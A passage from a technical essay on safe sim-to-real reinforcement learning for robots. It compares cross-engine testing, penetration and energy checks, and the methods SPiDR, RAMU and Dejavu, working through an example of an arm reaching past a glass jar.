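Testing a policy in a second physics engine changes many approximations at once, so it can reveal errors that nobody thought to vary. *UniLab* (2026) trains one policy in each of two engines, runs both policies in both engines without retraining, and always scores a policy with the reward settings from its training engine. A safety test would have to keep the definition of the cost fixed in the same way.

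A second simulator sometimes predicts hardware results well. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) trained a digging policy in Isaac Gym and tested it in a simulator that models soil more accurately. The full method succeeded more than 90% of the time both in that simulator and on a real excavator. A version without the main domain randomization stayed below 20% in both.

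A large drop is harder to interpret. Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PolySim*, trained a humanoid robot to imitate 14 motions in Isaac Sim and tested it in four simulators:

| Test simulator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Isaac Sim (training) | 95.7% |
| Genesis | 60.0% |
| Isaac Gym | 14.3% |
| MuJoCo | 3.6% |

Isaac Sim and Isaac Gym both use PhysX, but the policy's performance fell by more than 80 percentage points when it was moved between them. Differences in motors, settings or robot models can make a policy fail even if it doesn't exploit contact errors. In *SimEX* (2026), a coding agent developed robot programs in one simulator and then used them in another that it couldn't inspect. The success rate started near zero but rose sharply after one trial and one repair, so the original programs may have needed only a small adjustment.

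The second simulator also has faults. *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025) ran one policy for a four-legged robot in two simulators. In Isaac Gym the robot's heading oscillated, and in MuJoCo its feet slid while it stood still. Adjusting MuJoCo's friction almost eliminated the error when the robot stood still, but only by giving the feet unrealistic grip.

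Matching the two simulations takes work and can weaken the test. Morgenstein and Masetty (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, warn that physical parameters fitted for one simulator may not carry over to another, so a team would need to fit both to the same real measurements. *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026) moved a mug-grasping policy from PhysX to Newton with simplified collision shapes and a standard lifting motion. This setup tests how the policy approaches and grasps the handle, but not how it controls the mug during the lift.

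A few runs may also be too few to show whether two simulators differ. *PhySA* (2026) aimed to make a humanoid's movements smoother. In MuJoCo, its first run cut joint acceleration by 59.5%, but three repeat runs averaged a cut of only 7.2%. Three runs in Isaac averaged 2.2%, and neither average was statistically distinguishable from zero. Comparing the first MuJoCo run with the Isaac average would have suggested a large difference between the engines when there may be none.

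Agreement between engines doesn't prove that they are accurate either. *GAUGE* (2026) compared Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton with real measurements. In one contact test with a wooden object, their error scores were 2.72, 2.70 and 2.69. Because all three were about equally far from reality, agreement between them would have been weak evidence of accuracy, though similar scores don't prove that they made the same mistake. In the jar example, every engine that loads a forearm model without the bolt head will miss the same contact.

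Safety scores should be reported with a task score. Singh tested policies from several learned simulators in a separate physics model. Robots running policies from the two most damaged simulators never fell, but only because they stood still regardless of the command. Similarly, an arm that freezes in the second engine would have zero contact cost.

### Energy and penetration checks

Some simulator errors break physical laws so clearly that a test can detect them without a second simulator. Over any period, the mechanical energy of the objects can't rise by more than the work the robot does on them. The ejected can gained 2.4 joules without the robot touching it, so checking this limit would catch the error.

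*PhysCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated scenes, allows total momentum to change by at most 5% in a collision and requires an elastic collision to keep at least 95% of its kinetic energy. Changes in momentum can also be used to check a force reading. If a 1 kg jar changes velocity by 0.5 m/s in a collision, the contacts must have delivered a net impulse of 0.5 N·s. If the reported impulses add up to only 0.1 N·s, the reading is missing most of the force.

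Energy and momentum checks mostly find forces and motions that shouldn't exist. A forearm that passes through a divider without the simulator registering contact would pass, because it gains no energy. A wedged jar would also pass, because it doesn't move and its momentum stays at zero however hard the robot squeezes it.

Penetration depth, which some teams also penalise during training, is a weak test by itself. On RoboLab, Zhou and colleagues compared SimuGuard with a rule that flagged the episodes with the deepest overlaps, set to flag the same number of episodes as SimuGuard. The rule found 34% of the real artifacts, while SimuGuard found 84%. Of the episodes the rule flagged, 13% were real artifacts, compared with 26% for SimuGuard. Normal depth also varies with the simulator's contact settings, as *ComFree-Sim* (2026) found by changing two contact parameters in tests that dropped stacks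 of simple shapes.

Deep overlaps don't always affect the result. In LIBERO, 650 of the 2,000 stored starting scenes had objects sunk up to 37.7 mm into the floor or a table. MuJoCo pushed them out before the policy acted, and the policy succeeded in 96.2% of the episodes that began this way and 94.8% of the others. The reported depth can also be wrong, as it was for the can and the mug, so a team should calculate the distance between the shapes separately.

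### Tracking the error through training

To find out whether training is steering a policy towards an error, a team can save the policy at intervals and run each version in both the original and the corrected simulator. In these made-up results for the jar policy, the gap grows:

| Training updates | Simulated cost | Corrected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
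| 4,000 | 0.10 | 0.42 |

After 2,000 updates, the simulated cost has settled at the budget, but the corrected cost keeps rising. A constant gap between the two would suggest an error that affects every version of the policy about equally.

*PrimeSim* (2026) used a short form of this test. It measured a policy's success in a video world model and in a conventional simulator, before and after 200 steps of training in the world model. Two measurements can show that a gap has widened, but not when it started or whether it is still growing. More measurements also help with choosing which version to deploy, which *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) describes as largely ad hoc. If the chosen version has a much lower simulated cost than the versions saved just before and after it, luck may explain the difference.

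A growing gap isn't conclusive, because the policy may be making more contact as it improves, in which case even a harmless correction would change its cost more. Retraining in the corrected simulator helps separate these explanations. The team should then repeat the tests on the new policy, because other errors may remain. Dharna and colleagues recount that agents in the hide-and-seek experiment kept finding new physics bugs after the researchers had blocked an earlier trick.

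### A decision procedure for the jar

Suppose the finished jar policy has a simulated cost of 0.08 per reach, against a budget of 0.1. The team could proceed as follows:

1. Record every physics step of at least 150 new reaches and recompute the cost from the separate forces on the forearm. If it exceeds 0.1, as it would with frequent wedging, the policy's compliance depends on a readout error, and the team can go straight to step 5.
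2. Check the recordings for unexplained motion, energy or impulse, and measure the distances between shapes independently. Replay suspicious reaches and a set of controls with one brief change around the contact.
3. Run the policy again with smaller time steps and more solver iterations until the cost settles, then across the range of stiffness that the real jar might have. If the cost crosses 0.1 within that range, measure the jar before going further.
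4. Run the policy in a second engine with collision shapes taken from the real arm, including its bolts, and confirm that the arm still reaches the tin. Treat a higher cost as a reason to look for the cause, since the second engine may be the one at fault.
5. If correcting an identified error puts the cost above 0.1, reject the policy. To find out whether training exploited the error, compare saved versions of the policy and retrain several times in the corrected simulator.
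6. If the cost stays below 0.1 throughout, treat the policy as a candidate for careful tests on the real arm. The engines may still share an error, and none of these steps would show that a force below 150 N can crack the glass.

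## Training methods that discount unreliable simulation

A team can't correct simulator errors that it hasn't found. Some training methods are therefore designed to keep a policy from relying on doubtful parts of the simulation. They ignore suspicious results, add to the safety cost where the simulator seems unreliable, or change the physics so that certain errors can't occur.

### Discounting episodes with penetration

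Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *IndustReal*, trained a simulated arm to push pegs into holes with 0.5 to 0.6 mm of clearance. They knew that a policy could exploit false overlaps between the peg and the hole, so they wrote a separate program to measure them. It picks 1,000 points on and inside the peg, checks which of them lie inside the solid part of the socket, and records the deepest overlap δ in the episode. Their "simulation-aware policy update" then applies two rules:

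- If δ is more than 1 mm, training ignores the episode.
- Otherwise, training multiplies the episode's total reward by 1 − tanh(δ/ε).

The constant ε sets how quickly the weight falls. With ε = 1 mm, an episode keeps 80% of its reward at an overlap of 0.2 mm and 28% at 0.9 mm.

The researchers tested each version of the method in simulation with five random seeds and 1,000 trials per seed. The version with both rules succeeded in 84.9% to 87.6% of trials, whether they counted every success or only those with overlaps below 0.5 mm. The success rate never exceeded 40% with no correction or with either rule alone.

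The two rules work much better together than alone, which is surprising because with ε = 1 mm, weighting alone would already cut the reward of an episode with a 3 mm overlap to 0.5% of its original value. However, a reward near zero can still discourage the behaviour, while an episode that is filtered out has no effect. Early in training, when most attempts overlap, weighting alone may therefore teach the arm to stay away from the hole. Filtering alone treats an overlap of 0.9 mm as no worse than none.

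This comparison took place only in simulation. The full system succeeded in 83% to 99% of real trials, depending on the task, but those trials don't show how much the update contributed.

A year later, *AutoMate* (Tang, Akinola and colleagues, 2024) kept the update and applied it to 100 pairs of parts. The *IndustReal* method, including the update, averaged only 38% success in simulation on these parts. Adding demonstrations, made by simulating disassembly and reversing the paths, raised the average to 81.5%. On a real robot, policies trained for individual pairs succeeded in 86.5% of 200 trials. The researchers also had to edit the shapes of the parts, because most of the original models overlapped even when correctly assembled. With that overlap, a depth filter might have rejected a perfect insertion.

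Later work has improved real-world success in other ways. *SPARR* (2026) reports that simulation-trained assembly policies typically reach success rates of up to about 80%, and it adds a correction learned on the real robot. *InsertAnything* (2026) trained a policy only on a simulated hexagonal insertion, and the policy succeeded in 95% of trials across eight new real tasks. The method also reduced peak contact forces when the robot's estimate of the hole's position was slightly wrong, although a lower peak may still exceed a safety limit.

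Applying the *IndustReal* rules directly to a safety cost would be a mistake. Suppose 100 simulated reaches past the jar have a total cost of 12, and the ten reaches with deep overlaps account for 8 of it. The average cost is 0.12, which is over the budget of 0.1. If training excludes those ten reaches, the average falls to 4/90, or about 0.04, and the policy passes. Multiplying their costs by a weight below 1 also lowers the average. Both changes make doubtful behaviour look safer, whereas discounting its reward would make it less attractive. A safety method therefore has to raise the cost where the simulator may be unreliable.

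### SPiDR's bound on the real cost

SPiDR, a method by As and colleagues, raises the cost in this way. It relies on a bound on how much the real cost can exceed the simulated cost.

Suppose a robot follows a policy in the simulator for some steps and then switches to the real world. If it switches immediately, its expected total cost is the real cost. The later it switches, the closer the total comes to the simulated cost. Delaying the switch by one step changes only whether the simulator or reality determines the next state.

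Let V(s) be the expected real cost from state s onwards. Two quantities limit how much a one-step delay can change the total:

- D(s, a) is the distance between the simulated and real next states after action a in state s. If the next state is random, D is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one set of outcomes would have to move to match the other.
- L is the most that V can change per unit of distance between two states.

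Delaying the switch at step t therefore changes the total by at most γ^(t+1) · L · D. Adding up all the delays gives

C_real(π) ≤ C_sim(π) + γL · E[Σ γ^t · D(s_t, a_t)]

The weights γ^t add up to 1/(1 − γ), so if D̄ is the weighted average of D over the run, the bound becomes

C_real(π) ≤ C_sim(π) + γL/(1 − γ) · D̄

With domain randomization, both terms on the right are averages over the simulators.

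Suppose γ is 0.99, the simulator misplaces the jar by an average of 0.1 mm per step, and moving the jar by 1 mm changes the future cost by at most 0.01. The extra term is 99 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.099. With a budget of 0.1, the bound guarantees safety only if the simulated cost is at most 0.001.

To use the bound in training, As and colleagues turn it into a penalty at each step:

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + γL/(1 − γ) · D_max(s, a)

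Here D_max is the distance for the worst of the randomized simulators. This formula seems to count the length of the run twice, because the factor 1/(1 − γ) in the bound already comes from adding up the steps, and training adds up the penalties over the steps again. A penalty of γL · D_max per step would be enough.

The extra factor can only make the limit stricter, so the proof that the resulting policy is safe still holds. But with γ = 0.99, it makes the penalty 100 times larger. In the jar example, the penalties would total 9.9 instead of 0.099, and no policy with that error could meet the budget. The experiments avoid this problem because they replace all the constants with one adjustable number.

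### Replacing the unknown distance with disagreement

Nobody can compute D without data from the real robot. SPiDR instead gives the same state and action to n randomized simulators and measures how far their predictions differ. For each component of the state, such as a joint angle or the jar's position, it calculates the variance of the n predictions. The sum of these variances is the disagreement v(s, a), and the training cost becomes

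c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + λ · v(s, a)

Suppose eight simulators differ in the friction under the jar. When the arm leans on the jar, the jar stays still in four simulators and slides 2 mm in the other four. The variance of its position is 1 mm², so with λ = 0.5 per mm² the step gets an extra penalty of 0.5. If all eight predict the same position, the step gets no extra penalty.

Training works as follows:

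1. Draw a batch of simulators with random parameters to run the policy, and draw n more for each of them to measure disagreement.
2. At each step, let the policy choose an action, and record the reward, cost and next state from the simulator running it.
3. Have the n extra simulators predict the next state from the same starting point, and calculate v from their predictions.
4. Store c + λv in place of c, and continue from the next state recorded in step 2.
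5. Pass the recorded runs to any algorithm that solves a CMDP, with the budget unchanged.

As and colleagues varied n, the number of simulators compared, from 1 to 128 on three simulated walking and running tasks. With n = 1 there is no disagreement between simulators to measure, so the method is equivalent to plain domain randomization. The cost stayed within the budget on all three tasks when n was 8 or more, and larger values barely changed the reward. Training took only slightly longer than plain randomization for n up to 32.

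They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the following holds with high probability:

D_max ≤ C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n

The number ε limits how far the real physics may differ from the randomized mixture, and C₁ to C₄ are constants. Adding simulators shrinks the last two terms but leaves the ε term unchanged. The proof also assumes that the predictions always have some minimum spread, so v never reaches zero and a large enough λ can cover the leftover terms. However, the constants grow with the number of possible states, which is infinite for a robot that moves continuously.

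Disagreement may therefore be better at showing where a simulator is unreliable than how wrong it is. Singh found this in the learned simulator for a four-legged robot, where five output networks share a base. Their disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the errors of 100-step predictions. But only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. A method that relied on the size of the disagreement would have badly underestimated the error. SPiDR's simulators use physical equations instead of neural networks, but they also share most of their structure.

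### Why contact weakens the guarantee

Contact can make L very large. Suppose a fingertip passes just beside the jar at no cost, but moving it 0.1 mm closer would knock the jar over and add 1 to the expected cost. L is then at least 10 per millimetre, 1,000 times the value in the earlier example, and the same average error of 0.1 mm adds 99 to the bound. With a cost of at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, no policy can have a total cost above 100, so the bound is almost uninformative.

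If the expected cost jumps between a miss and a hit, no finite L exists and the proof doesn't apply. Randomness in the policy or the starting positions can smooth the jump, but L may still be large. The proof also uses the same L for every state, so a sharp change near the jar inflates the penalty for errors in empty space. A team can choose a smaller λ to keep training workable, but then it can't tell from the simulation whether λ is large enough.

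The simulators can also all make the same error. Suppose the forearm model omits a bolt head that sticks out 5 mm. In every simulator, the forearm passes 2 mm above the jar, but in reality the bolt hits the glass. Because the simulators' predictions match, measuring their disagreement doesn't reveal the error. Adding more simulators from the same engine doesn't help, so the ablation on ensemble size doesn't show that the method catches errors of this kind.

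As and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption. They require a minimum spread in the predictions because the variance underestimates any error if the predictions collapse to a single point. They also measure ε with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if something can happen in reality that has zero probability in the randomized mixture. If the real jar can jam against the side wall of the shelf but no simulated jar can, the guarantee doesn't cover the robot.

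SPiDR also fails to catch readout and proxy errors, because its theory assumes that the simulator and the real world use the same cost function. A forearm wedged between the jar and a divider barely moves in any simulator, so the predictions agree, and the net force reading keeps the cost at zero. Adding that reading to the quantities compared across simulators wouldn't help, because it would be falsely low in all of them. If a force below the limit can crack the glass, the policy is unsafe even if the simulators match reality perfectly.

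### What SPiDR achieved in simulated tests

Despite these gaps, SPiDR worked well in a simulated race-car test where all its training simulators shared a serious error. They left out the forces between the tyres and the ground, which the test simulator included. SPiDR was the only method that kept the car within its safety budget.

The likely reason is that the simulators disagreed most where the missing forces mattered. A difference in throttle response changes the next position more when the car is driving hard, which is also when real tyres slip. SPiDR's policies drove more slowly, which reduced both the disagreement and the slip. Disagreement can therefore guard against an error that all the simulators share, if that error tends to occur where they differ for other reasons.

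Something similar could happen with the jar. If the simulators vary friction and stiffness, they will disagree about most collisions, so SPiDR will favour paths with less and gentler contact. This should also reduce the harm from errors in many properties the team didn't think to vary. It won't help with the missing bolt head, because no simulator detects a collision there.

In five other simulated tests, As and colleagues used training and test simulators that differed in properties such as friction, body density or the length of a pole. SPiDR met the limit in all five, but neither plain domain randomization nor training in a single simulator did. The average penalty was larger than the measured cost gap on every task, although the margin was close to zero on a humanoid walking task. For a cart balancing a pole, the disagreement peaked when the pole was nearly upright, where a tiny push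 decides which way it falls.

Only one of the six tests, a Safety Gym navigation task, had a safety metric that depended on the physics engine's contacts. It counted hitting vases or setting them moving as unsafe. The test changed the robot's mass, damping and motor strength but used the same engine for contact. The experiments therefore show that SPiDR can handle errors in simulating how a robot moves, including on real hardware, but they don't test whether it can handle a wrong contact model.

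Because SPiDR is cautious, a policy may avoid actions that are safe and earn high reward in reality but are uncertain in simulation. The loss of reward was modest in these tests. Cutting the budget is simpler, but As and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to adding the same penalty in every state, including those that the simulator models well.

### Robust CMDPs

Another approach is to require safety in the worst case. A robust CMDP considers a set of possible worlds and asks for

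maximise min J_p(π) subject to max C_p(π) ≤ d

where p ranges over the set. The limit must hold in every world, including the least favourable one. This is hard to solve, partly because the world with the lowest reward may not be the one with the highest cost.

Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a softer version called RAMU. It trains in one simulator and invents variations of each step it records. If a coordinate changed from s to s′, the variations replace s′ with

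s + (s′ − s)(1 + x)

where x is a random number between −0.2 and 0.2. RAMU creates five such variations, estimates the future cost from each, and gives the worst ones extra weight. With the settings in the main experiments, the worst of the five counts for 46% of the estimate and the best for 6%. If the five estimated costs are 0, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.4, their plain average is 0.10, but RAMU trains on 0.21.

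Queeney and Benosman prove that this is equivalent to planning for the worst distribution of worlds within a set that depends on the variations. The variations above are poorly suited to contact because they stretch or shrink the motion that the simulator produced, so a coordinate that stays still has no variation. The method would treat the position of a wedged forearm as certain. RAMU also lets the worst case change independently at every state and action, so the friction under the jar could be high at one moment and low at the next. This makes the method more cautious than a real shelf requires.

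They tested policies on five simulated tasks while changing the physics. The table gives the share of policies that met the safety limit, along with reward and cost relative to ordinary safe reinforcement learning.

| Training method | Within limit | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe reinforcement learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| RAMU without extra weight on bad outcomes | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
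| Domain randomization, right parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization, wrong parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Training against an adversary | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

Policies trained with RAMU earned about 5% less reward than those trained with domain randomization that varied the right parameter, but they were slightly safer, and RAMU did not require knowing what would change. Randomizing the wrong parameter was barely better than not randomizing, so varying friction may help little when the real error is in the shape of the arm.

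Stricter worst-case planning can improve safety further. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) considers the worst individual world instead of the worst distribution of worlds. Its policies were safe in 87% of test environments, compared with 80% for RAMU, but earned slightly less reward.

None of these methods was safe in every test, even though the tests made fairly simple changes to the simulated physics. In a comparison by As and colleagues, RAMU and SPiDR performed similarly on the walking and balancing tasks, but SPiDR did much better on the race car, where the training simulator omitted a physical effect entirely.

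### Adjusting caution during deployment

SPiDR and RAMU fix the level of caution before the robot starts work. The method in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) starts cautiously and becomes less cautious as the robot learns about its surroundings.

During training, a neural network learns to summarise the environment from recorded steps, and the policy takes this summary as an input. Another network predicts the range of possible total costs. A setting η between 0 and 1 determines how much of that range counts. The policy uses the average of the full range when η = 0, and only the average of the worst quarter when η = 0.75. If four equally likely outcomes cost 4, 6, 8 and 14, the cost is 8 at η = 0 and 14 at η = 0.75. A policy with a cost budget of 10 would therefore choose a more careful action at η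 = 0.75 than at η = 0.

After N real steps, the summary has an average error of ε(N), and the expected cost without extra caution is at most

d + L·ε(N)

where L now measures how quickly the cost changes with the summary. The policy stays within the budget if the extra caution lowers the cost by at least L·ε(N). As the robot gathers data, ε(N) falls, so η can fall too. Han and Feng estimate these quantities in simulation before deployment.

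The guarantee assumes that the real environment belongs to the range of simulated ones and doesn't change during deployment. It also ensures a suitable η only after some minimum number of real steps, so the robot's first actions depend on settings calibrated in simulation. A single early mistake near a jar may break the glass. As with SPiDR, L can be very large if a slight difference turns a miss into a collision.

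Unlike SPiDR's theory, the theory allows the cost function to vary between environments. Because the robot records its real costs, a touch sensor on the forearm could in principle reveal that contact has a higher cost than expected. But if every training simulator assigns zero cost to wedging, the policy has never learned how to respond.

Han and Feng tested the method on the Safety Gym navigation task and on a simulated self-driving car, using new simulated environments for deployment:

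| Method | Navigation reward | Navigation cost (budget 10) | Driving reward | Driving cost (budget 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable caution | 49.6 | 8.9 | 365 | 16.8 |
| SPiDR | 43.4 | 11.2 | 280 | 18.5 |
| Domain randomization | 83.2 | 35.9 | 405 | 21.6 |
| Single simulator | 91.4 | 29.6 | 284 | 31.0 |
| Robust training against observation errors | 12.9 | 24.1 | 366 | 27.8 |

On the navigation task, domain randomization stayed within the budget during training, with a cost of 9.6, but its cost rose to 35.9 in the new environments. Adjustable caution met both limits and earned more reward than SPiDR, but 40% less than domain randomization on navigation and 10% less on driving. When the researchers removed the method's early caution, its navigation cost started above the budget and fell only as the robot gathered data.

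SPiDR slightly exceeded the navigation budget in Han and Feng's tests, although it had met the limit on the same task in As and colleagues' tests. Han and Feng used different test environments and a different training algorithm, and SPiDR's result also depends on λ. SPiDR's safety in one set of simulated tests may therefore not carry over to another. No outside group has tested Han and Feng's method in a comparable way, and their experiments did not include a real robot.

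### Training in several engines

If simulators with the same contact model can all be wrong together, training in several engines is an obvious remedy. Lei and colleagues, who tested a humanoid's motions in four simulators, also trained one policy across several engines at once. For one motion, they measured success in MuJoCo, which they had not used in training:

| Training engines | Success in MuJoCo |
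|---|---|
| Isaac Gym, randomized | 10% |
| Isaac Sim, randomized | 10% |
| Isaac Sim and Isaac Gym | 10% |
| Isaac Sim, Isaac Gym and Genesis | 100% |

Combining the two PhysX-based simulators, Isaac Sim and Isaac Gym, helped the robot follow the motion more closely but didn't raise the success rate. Adding Genesis raised the success rate, but the policy may have succeeded because Genesis has a solver similar to that of MuJoCo, the test engine. That possibility makes the result weaker evidence that the policy would cope with real contact, although Lei and colleagues' policies also worked on a real humanoid. The experiment had no safety limit.

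Each round of training took only 0.1 to 0.3 seconds longer than in the slowest engine alone. A team still has to model the robot in every engine and wait for the slowest one.

SPiDR could also use predictions from several physics engines, so that differences between their contact models would add to the cost. But engines also handle motors and joints differently, and those differences could outweigh the ones from contact and make the policy too cautious.

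### Engines that forbid penetration

The *IndustReal* update discards results with deep overlaps. A penetration-free engine prevents the overlaps from happening, so training can use every episode. Midas, the simulator that Chen and colleagues compared with Bullet, does this with a method called incremental potential contact. At each time step of length h, it finds the new positions x that minimise

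I(x) + h² · [Ψ(x) + B(x) + P(x)]

The term I accounts for inertia, Ψ for deformation energy, B for contact and friction, and P for joints and their limits. B includes the steeply rising energy that keeps surfaces apart.

Chen and colleagues report that Midas can handle detailed shapes and gaps as small as 0.0001 mm. A simulated USB stick went into its port in Midas but not in Bullet, even after they had divided the parts into many convex pieces. They also measured the smallest force with which a gripper could hold a cube. This force rose in proportion to the cube's mass and doubled when they halved the friction, as Coulomb's law predicts.

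Those checks involve a steady hold, so they don't show that Midas gives the right peak force when an arm hits a jar. That force still depends on the stiffness of the arm and the jar. Preventing overlap also doesn't correct a wrong friction coefficient, a missing bolt head or a cost function that adds opposing forces together.

The method takes a lot of computing time because each step requires repeated optimisation and collision checks. The original version treated every object as deformable, which is inefficient for stiff robot parts. Midas reduces the work by describing each rigid part with 12 numbers, though this is still twice as many as in a standard rigid-body description.

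SPiDR and RAMU make the policy give up some reward for caution, whereas a penetration-free engine removes only the reward that the policy could have gained by passing through solid objects. The policy may still press a part against a container wall as hard as the motors allow.

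## Deciding on deployment with real-world data

However a team trains the jar policy, it has to decide whether to let the arm work among real jars. The most direct evidence comes from running the policy on the real arm and counting violations, but a short run of trials without violations is still consistent with a wide range of violation rates.

### What clean trials can rule out

Suppose each real reach is either clean or a violation, and the reaches are independent. If the true violation rate is p, the chance that n reaches are all clean is (1 − p)^n. When this chance is 5% or less, n clean reaches rule out violation rates of p or higher at 95% confidence.

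| Clean trials | Violation rates excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | above 26% |
| 29 | above 10% |
| 59 | above 5% |
| 299 | above 1% |
| 2,995 | above 0.1% |

Most robot evaluations belong near the top of this table. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2025) reports that most studies use about 20 to 40 trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) gives a range of 10 to 60 for robots that handle objects. The shield that Corsi and colleagues tested prevented every collision in 18 episodes, but that result is still consistent with a collision rate of 15%.

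Small tests also reject safe policies. A policy with a true violation rate of 5% has only a 23% chance of completing 29 reaches without a violation. After one violation, the team may want to run more trials. A test that allows one violation in 46 reaches also excludes rates above 10%, but if the team switches to it only after seeing the violation, a policy with a true rate of 10% would pass about 7% of the time, instead of less than 5%.

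A low violation rate doesn't guarantee a low safety cost either. If 1% of reaches wedge the forearm for 20 steps each, the expected cost is 0.2, twice the budget of 0.1.

A real trial of an unsafe policy can cause the harm it is meant to detect, which is a reason to use simulated trials instead. But completing 10,000 simulated reaches without a safety violation rules out a high violation rate only in the simulator.

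### Testing a policy before it runs

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, describe Dejavu, a method that estimates a new policy's real cost without running that policy on the robot. It needs a baseline policy that already works safely on the hardware. The method works as follows:

1. Train a candidate policy in simulation, starting from the baseline, and then freeze it. Any training method will do, including SPiDR.
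2. Run the baseline on the real robot and record its states, actions and costs.
3. Weight the recorded costs to estimate what the candidate's cost would have been.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the candidate's expected cost, and update it as more data arrive.
5. If the bound falls within the budget, deploy the candidate as the new baseline. If the data run out first, keep the old baseline and its recordings, and test another candidate.

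The weights in step 3 correct for differences in how often the two policies choose each action. At each step, Dejavu divides the candidate's probability of taking the recorded action by the baseline's probability. It multiplies these ratios from the start of the run up to the current step, then multiplies that step's cost by the product.

Suppose a reach has two steps, and at each step the arm passes either wide of the jar or close to it. The baseline passes close 10% of the time and the candidate 40%. The ratio of the candidate's probability to the baseline's is 0.4/0.1 = 4 for passing close and 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 for passing wide. Passing close at both steps wedges the forearm and adds 1 to the cost.

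| Path | Baseline frequency | Candidate frequency | Weight | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, wide | 81% | 36% | 0.44 | 0 |
| Wide, close | 9% | 24% | 2.67 | 0 |
| Close, wide | 9% | 24% | 2.67 | 0 |
| Close, close | 1% | 16% | 16 | 1 |

The baseline's expected cost is 0.01. The weighted cost is 0.01 × 16 = 0.16, which is exactly what the candidate would incur and exceeds the budget of 0.1. This calculation doesn't require the candidate to touch a real jar. It also doesn't use the simulator's contact physics, because the real jar and divider determined what happened after each recorded action.

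### A bound that allows early stopping

A few hundred baseline reaches would contain only a few wedges, so the estimate could be far off by chance. Dejavu therefore calculates an upper bound with a betting confidence sequence, which is easiest to explain with direct trials.

Imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the claim that the violation rate is 10%. After each trial, the capital is multiplied by

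1 + λ(0.1 − Y)

where Y is 1 for a violation and 0 for a clean trial, and λ is the stake. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A capital of 20 therefore rejects the claim at 95% confidence.

With the largest possible stake, 1/0.9, the capital reaches 20 after 29 clean trials, as in the earlier table, but a single violation would reduce it to zero. Dejavu uses at most half that stake, so a clean trial multiplies the capital by at most 1.056 and a violation at worst halves it. At half the largest stake, the capital reaches 20 after 56 clean trials, and each violation requires about 13 more.

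Because the guarantee covers the chance of ever reaching 20, the team can check the result after every trial and stop at any time. Dejavu places such bets against every possible value of the candidate's expected cost. The upper bound is the highest value that the bets haven't rejected.

A robot that is updated for years will go through many tests, each with some chance of approving an unsafe policy. Dejavu sets one allowance for this risk over the robot's lifetime and divides it among an unlimited series of baselines. The first gets half, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, and the shares add up to 1. Each baseline's share covers all the candidates tested against it. When a candidate passes, its test's allowance moves to the next baseline, so later tests don't become impossibly strict while candidates keep passing.

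In the experiments, the lifetime allowance was 7.5%, with another 2.5% for the chance that the first baseline was unsafe. If the method's assumptions hold, the chance that any deployed policy ever exceeds the budget is at most their sum, 10%.

### Three benchmarks without a real robot

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks, running the whole update process 20 times on each. The "production" environments that stood in for reality were also simulated.

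| | HalfCheetahVelocity | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| What adds to the cost | Running faster than 3.21 m/s | Entering a hazard zone or being by a wall | Stepping on an icy tile |
| Budget | 5 | 8 | 1.4 |
| Production data per run (average) | 9.57 million steps | 8.65 million steps | 0.80 million steps |
| Average weight kept after clipping | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

In the first two tasks, the production environment differed from the training simulator in motor strength, mass and damping, and PointGoal also had an action delay. Both environments used the same physics engine, and none of the three costs measured contact force. The tests therefore show how Dejavu performs when the simulator's motor and body parameters are wrong, but not when its contact model is wrong.

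According to Tangri and Calliess, Dejavu met its lifetime guarantee on all three tasks. They plot the share of runs with an unsafe policy but don't report how many unsafe candidates passed. The guarantee has a 10% allowance, so unsafe deployments in two of 20 runs would be consistent with it. An older method that also tests candidates on recorded data was safe too, but its policies barely improved. After the researchers tuned its penalty for each production environment, SPiDR stayed within the budget but earned lower rewards.

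Dejavu needs a lot of data. Collecting 9.57 million steps, enough for a long series of updates, would take a robot 133 hours at 20 decisions per second, or under six days of continuous operation. A laboratory that resets the shelf by hand after every reach would need far longer.

### When the bound could be too low

Dejavu works only if the baseline sometimes takes the actions that the candidate would take. Many conventional controllers always take the same action in the same situation, so their recordings contain no information about alternatives. Tangri and Calliess reduce this problem by penalising candidates during training for deviating far from the baseline.

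The problem is worse when a candidate exploits the simulator. For example, it may learn to wedge its forearm because the simulator computes almost no force when it does. A safe baseline rarely does this, so the few recordings that show the resulting harm need very large weights.

Dejavu clips every weight at a maximum, which was about 2.72 in the experiments. In the jar example, clipping cuts the weight of the wedged path from 16 to 2.72 and the estimated cost from 0.16 to 0.027. With enough data, the unsafe candidate would pass. The proof of safety assumes that no weight exceeds the maximum.

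A team can check for clipping because the average weight would otherwise be 1. In the jar example it falls to 0.87, and all the missing weight belongs to the one harmful path. The averages of 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98 in the benchmarks show that clipping happened there too. Tangri and Calliess prove that the resulting underestimate of cost is at most

c_max · Σ γ^t · (1 − w_t)

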